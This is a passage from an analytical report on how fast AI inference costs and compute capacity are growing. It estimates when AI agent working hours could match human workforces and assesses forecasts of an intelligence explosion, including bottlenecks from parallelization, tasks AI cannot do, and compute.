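The rate at which costs fall varies a lot. Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on the games, or roughly 7-fold to 10-fold a year, and 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics, or roughly 16-fold to 19-fold a year. On average, they fell 66% a quarter when a model first reached a score, but 32% a quarter two years later. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the cost on FrontierMath barely moved for a long time and then fell sharply in mid-2026.

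Developers may also train their models for well-known tests. Emberson and Roodman included tests with random elements to guard against this, and costs fell more slowly on those. Some of the 13-fold fall therefore probably comes from training for the tests and wouldn't carry over to ordinary work.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline. The study combined old price lists saved by the Internet Archive with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Among models that offered the best score for their price, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it used so few models that the data are also consistent with no decline.

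Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025, which excludes the early price cuts of 2023 and those of 2026. On GPQA Diamond, they found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

### Why the two rates can't be multiplied

The price of a given level of AI performance falls when computing gets cheaper, when sellers accept thinner margins or when models need less computing. Only the last of these lets the same chips do more work. Multiplying the 13-fold annual fall in price by the 2.5-fold annual growth in chips therefore gives far too high an estimate of how fast the world's capacity for work of a given quality grows, at 33-fold a year.

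Cheaper hardware is the easiest part of the price decline to remove. If each dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the price of an answer falls by a third each year even with an unchanged model. The chip count already includes those better chips, so multiplying it by the full price decline would count them twice.

Margins are harder to remove because companies rarely disclose them and they can change quickly. Early in 2026 Patel used Anthropic's last reported margin to estimate that $60 billion of revenue would take roughly $40 billion of computing, or $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of computing. The company's later prospectus implies a much wider margin on paying customers for the first half of the year. A company with such a margin can cut prices by accepting a smaller one, without its chips doing any more work. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but don't test, that the first company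 to reach a new level charges a premium until others catch up, which would explain why prices fall fastest at the start.

OpenAI's price cut of July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell lower margins from efficiency gains. The company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in one day. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, had found ways to make serving more efficient, for example by removing work that left GPUs idle. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* presents the cut as part of a price war. Both accounts may be right, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the cut came from efficiency and how much from lower margins.

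The best available way around this is to look at freely downloadable models, as Gundlach and colleagues do. Anyone with enough chips can serve such a model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. For these models, costs fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and mathematics. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves about 3.2-fold a year from better models and software.

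The same corrections can be applied to Epoch AI's figure. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, prices fell 1.15 times as fast across all models as among downloadable ones on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as fast on mathematics. If that difference reflects shrinking margins:

> 13 ÷ 1.49 ÷ (1.15 to 2.5) ≈ 3.5-fold to 7.6-fold a year

This is rough because the two studies cover different years and tests. It also assumes that operators pay less for computing each year, but Patel reports that the price of renting an H100 rose in 2026.

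The cost of a task can fall by less than the number of tokens it takes. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, where reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell almost 9-fold, but the cost fell only about 3-fold because the newer model had a higher price per token.

Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily produce more finished work, because users move to larger models and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress disappeared when they held cost constant. If the computing needed for each answer from the best model rises even 3-fold a year while chip capacity rises 2.5-fold, the world can produce fewer of those answers each year. The rise in cost may have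 been unusually steep because reasoning models arrived during the period studied.

### Likely growth rates

The table gives annual growth in capacity through 2028. The first row follows from the sales projections. The second row also accounts for newer chips serving agents better than their arithmetic speed suggests. Chips sold in mid-2026 showed an extra gain of about 1.3-fold a year, and the three columns assume none, half and all of that gain. The last row multiplies the second row by efficiency gains of 2-fold, 3-fold and 5-fold a year, which include better serving software.

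| Annual growth | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic capacity of the chips | 1.8× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Agent capacity at a fixed model | 1.8× | 2.5× | 3.3× |
| Agent capacity at fixed quality | about 4× | about 8× | about 17× |

The high figure for a fixed model is close to the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI assumed when it predicted a compute crunch. The efficiency gains are judgements based on the corrected price data. The low value of 2-fold for these gains reflects the slower price falls that Epoch AI found two years after a model first reached a given score.

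No column covers a fall in spending. If sales dropped to half their 2026 level and stayed there, the arithmetic capacity of the stock would still grow about 1.3-fold a year through 2028.

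## When machine output could match human output

The date depends on which people's output the machines have to match. Li and Bye compare AI agents with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Two larger groups are the world's knowledge workers, about 1 billion people, and everyone with a job, about 3.6 billion. The table is based on a 40-hour week for people and a 168-hour week for agents.

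| Workforce | People | Hours a week | Agents that would run as many hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| US knowledge workers | 100 million | 4 billion | 24 million |
| The world's knowledge workers | 1 billion | 40 billion | 240 million |
| All workers | 3.6 billion | 144 billion | 860 million |

The 1 billion figure is a round number with no official source. Using the ILO's count of 720 million managers, professionals and technicians instead would make the dates below about four months earlier. The total for all workers includes manual jobs, so it mainly gives a sense of scale.

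### The date calculation

If capacity grows by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches a target is:

> Years = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(annual growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Li and Bye estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run enough agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. Agent capacity may grow about 2.5-fold a year after that. For the world's knowledge workers:

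> High start: ln(1,000 ÷ 700) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.4 years
>
> Low start: ln(1,000 ÷ 140) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 2.1 years

These results assume that every chip runs agents. If only 20% do, the wait grows by ln(5) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 1.8 years.

| Target | All chips run agents | 20% of chips run agents |
|---|---|---|
| US knowledge workers | before the end of 2027 | between 2027 and spring 2029 |
| The world's knowledge workers | spring 2028 to early 2030 | early 2030 to late 2031 |
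| All workers | autumn 2029 to mid-2031 | mid-2031 to spring 2033 |

The dates are not very sensitive to the starting count. Halving the count delays each date by nine months, and a tenfold error moves it by two and a half years. The growth rate matters more for distant targets. Starting from 28 million worker-equivalents, which is 20% of the low estimate, capacity would match the world's knowledge workers after 3.9 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, but after 6.1 years if it grew 1.8-fold. Dates after 2030 are especially doubtful because a shortage of power or money could slow growth by then.

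More efficient models could bring all the dates forward. If capacity at a fixed quality grows about 8-fold a year, those 28 million worker-equivalents become 1 billion in 1.7 years instead of 3.9. If every chip ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents could work more hours than all the world's workers by the end of 2027.

These dates are for capacity in hours and don't measure how much work gets done. A rough correction is possible for software tasks, where an hour of a successful agent's time may be worth 0.2 to 2.2 hours of a person's. With 20% of chips running agents, this correction widens the range for the world's knowledge workers to between spring 2029 and mid-2033.

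Counting text gives an earlier date. People speak about 1.6 billion tokens per second, and reported AI traffic in early 2026 probably included 195 to 560 million output tokens per second. If that output grows 2.5-fold a year, models would produce as many tokens as people speak sometime between early 2027 and spring 2028, although much of that text would go unread.

### Forecasts based on the growth of AI labour

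*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the growth rates of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers, adjusted for skill, grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold a year and the computing power for inference grows 2.5-fold. At those rates, once machines do as much research as people, total research effort will start to grow at roughly the machines' rate.

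For example, they imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert AI researchers, compared with about 10 million human ones:

> ln(10 million ÷ 100,000) ÷ ln(25) ≈ 1.4 years

The 25-fold rate is probably too high. The 10-fold fall in cost comes mainly from prices, which also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. One of their own footnotes supports a slower rate. If developers balance model size and training data in the usual way, making a model half as expensive to run takes four times the effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective training compute grows about 10-fold a year, so the number of researchers that the chips could run would grow by:

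> √10 × 2.5 ≈ 8-fold a year

At this rate, the number of AI researchers would grow from 100,000 to 10 million in 2.2 years. That is still very fast, and it is more growth than their main conclusion requires. They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, or roughly double every year.

The argument doesn't establish when AI will match human researchers in ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely within two decades and possible within a few years, citing test scores and the growing length of tasks that models could complete.

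Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a more specific forecast in 2024. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, enough to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers, and soon afterward at ten times human speed or more. The estimate assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, so 100 million researchers would produce:

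> 100 million × 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 170 million tokens per second

The world's models were probably already producing more than that in early 2026, yet they were clearly not doing the work of 100 million researchers. The conversion rate is much too generous for current models. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, 170 million tokens per second would match the output of 600,000 to 6 million people working at once. Aschenbrenner says the exact number matters little, which is fair, since even 600,000 capable researchers would be more than a thousand times the few hundred he counted at a leading lab.

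Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a forecast about ability as well as numbers. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and could arrive as early as 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a follow-up from 2026, says it could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer. There he imagines 50 million such geniuses in about 2027, able to take ten actions for every one of ours.

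Fifty million is an illustration, but by Epoch AI's range of 33 million to 171 million agents, the hardware could come close to supporting that many if every chip ran them. The speed is also realistic, since an agent that writes 60 tokens per second is about 17 times as fast as a narrator reading aloud. These figures don't show whether the models will be geniuses. For that, Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI models, relies on their steady improvement over the past decade and their growing role in building their successors.

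### How capacity can be ample and capability late

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

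- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century makes the forecast even more cautious:

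> By 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
>
> By 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%

These dates are compatible with a crossing in working hours around 2030. The crossing date is estimated from the hours that agents could run using existing models. The panel's date is for a system that beats professionals in every occupation, so it depends on the hardest one. In the years between, the world could have more agent hours than human office hours and still need people for much of the work.

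If capability lags behind capacity, the change could be abrupt. Companies would already own enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of a new model and would only have to load it. Cost might slow this down. A system that costs five times as much as a person would count as AGI under the panel's definition, but few employers would use it to replace staff.

The panel may also be too cautious about software. It forecast results on METR's tests, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened in April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

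The length of task that models complete with 50% success has doubled every four to seven months, according to METR figures cited by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If the length at 80% success grows at the same rate:

> log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings ≈ 5 to 10 months

That would put eight-hour tasks between autumn 2026 and early 2027, about three years before the experts' median date. Superforecasters, who expected them by 2028, would be closer. But METR's tasks have clear success criteria, so rapid progress on them is only modest evidence of similar progress on other kinds of work.

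A narrower milestone could therefore come much sooner than AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses one such milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The project's forecasts had moved slightly earlier by August 2026.

METR has also assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. The assessment covers one lab and relies heavily on judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A workshop reported in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reached no consensus on how fast AI research will become automated or how much that will matter.

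I give the 2047–2050 medians little weight as a forecast for most office work, but they are easier to defend as a forecast for all occupations together.

### Dividing the work

Even if machines match people in ability and hours, they may not match them in results. Trammell (2026) contrasts production with research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two identical research teams may only make the same discovery twice. Adding researchers therefore helps only to the extent that someone can split the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

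Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to lower a factory's cost of making robots. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers software for coordinating teams of agents.

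This matters most once AI can do AI research. Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that automated researchers would soon outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude and make progress much faster. Standard models of this process assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell argues that the result depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

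- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse, which credits Trammell for the point, shows how much the assumption matters. In their main model, 100 times as much research effort makes progress about 30 times as fast. Extending that rule to 10 million times the effort, their conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, gives:

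> 10,000,000^0.75 ≈ 180,000 times as fast

This does not account for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If progress instead rises with the logarithm of research effort, the same increase raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, only a 13-fold increase. That would still be enough for a century of progress in a decade, but they concede that this is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find.

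AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything that earlier copies knew, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell agrees, but expects this to bring a large one-time gain rather than remove the limit. Identical copies also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make copies whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do.

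Nobody knows how tight the limit is. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing at what size extra agents stop helping.

### Bottleneck tasks

A project can also stall on the tasks that machines can't do. Tadepalli's model of AI research allows a numerical example. In the model, AI can do some share of the research tasks and people do the rest. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on those that remain. Extra work on one task can only partly make up for too little work on another.

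The model has a parameter, σ, for how easily tasks can substitute for one another. At zero, they can't do so at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed this multiple of what people could do alone:

> (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The values in the next table were calculated for this report using Tadepalli's formulas. Each entry is total research capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

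| Share of tasks AI can do | Machine labour equal to human labour | 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 2 | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 210 | 370 |

When AI can do only 10% of research tasks, even unlimited machine labour raises research capacity by less than a third. When it can do 70%, increasing machine labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour raises capacity only from 8 to 20. With 1,000 times human labour, improving the models to do 90% of the tasks instead of 70% raises capacity tenfold, far more than any number of extra chips could.

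The limits would be much lower if tasks couldn't substitute for one another. With σ at zero, unlimited machine labour on 70% of the tasks would raise capacity to only 3.3 times the human level (1 ÷ 0.3), instead of 22 times.

Aschenbrenner accepts that the last 30% of a job can hold back the rest, but argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate completely because it happens on computers. He expected the hardest tasks to cause a delay of a couple of years. That is plausible for AI research, but it doesn't apply to jobs that require a person's presence, signature or legal responsibility.

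Tadepalli also uses the model to test whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. It kept accelerating in 49% of simulations covering the uncertainty in each input. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate a roughly even chance. Sustained acceleration would make the crossing dates earlier, because better software would let the same chips do more work. The largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's result is how fast models become more efficient, one of the hardest growth rates to measure.

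### Experiments and physical work

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking can replace only some of those tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for two inputs that depend on each other. With equal weights, it is:

> Speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

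Both inputs start at 1, and a more negative ρ means that labour is a worse substitute for compute. With ρ at −0.2 and compute fixed, a million times as much labour would speed up progress about 24-fold, more than the tenfold gain that Aschenbrenner expected from a similar increase. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed it up only about 30-fold. With ρ at −0.5, that limit falls to fourfold, so the conclusion depends heavily on ρ, which is hard to measure.

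Aschenbrenner considers limited compute the most important bottleneck and credits James Bradbury with the best version of the objection. Bradbury points out that tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute little to the leading models, probably because they lack compute, which suggests that more research effort alone would not speed up progress much. Aschenbrenner replies that many of these academics worked on other problems and didn't know the labs' unpublished methods. He adds that automated researchers could save compute by checking code more carefully to avoid mistakes and by running only the most informative experiments. Colleagues at AI labs told him that these measures could cut the compute for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Savings of that size would allow a large acceleration, but far less than a millionfold one.

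Outside computing, physical processes often limit how fast experiments can go. Amodei points out that cells and animals take time to grow, and that many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. If a project needs four animal studies in sequence and each takes six months, it will take at least two years no matter how many agents plan the studies and analyse the results. Particle physicists, by contrast, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so more thinking would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

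Amodei nevertheless expects a large speedup in biology, because many discoveries came later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of insight caused delays like this, more and better researchers could shorten them without faster experiments. Amodei estimates that such researchers could make major discoveries in biology ten or more times as often. Clinical trials would still delay the benefits to patients.

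MacAskill and Moorhouse reply more broadly that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials stay slow. They add that researchers could reuse old data and put far more thought into each new experiment. This is a good argument that total scientific output would rise sharply, but a weaker one about living standards, because faster progress in mathematics can't make up for a shortage of houses or nurses.
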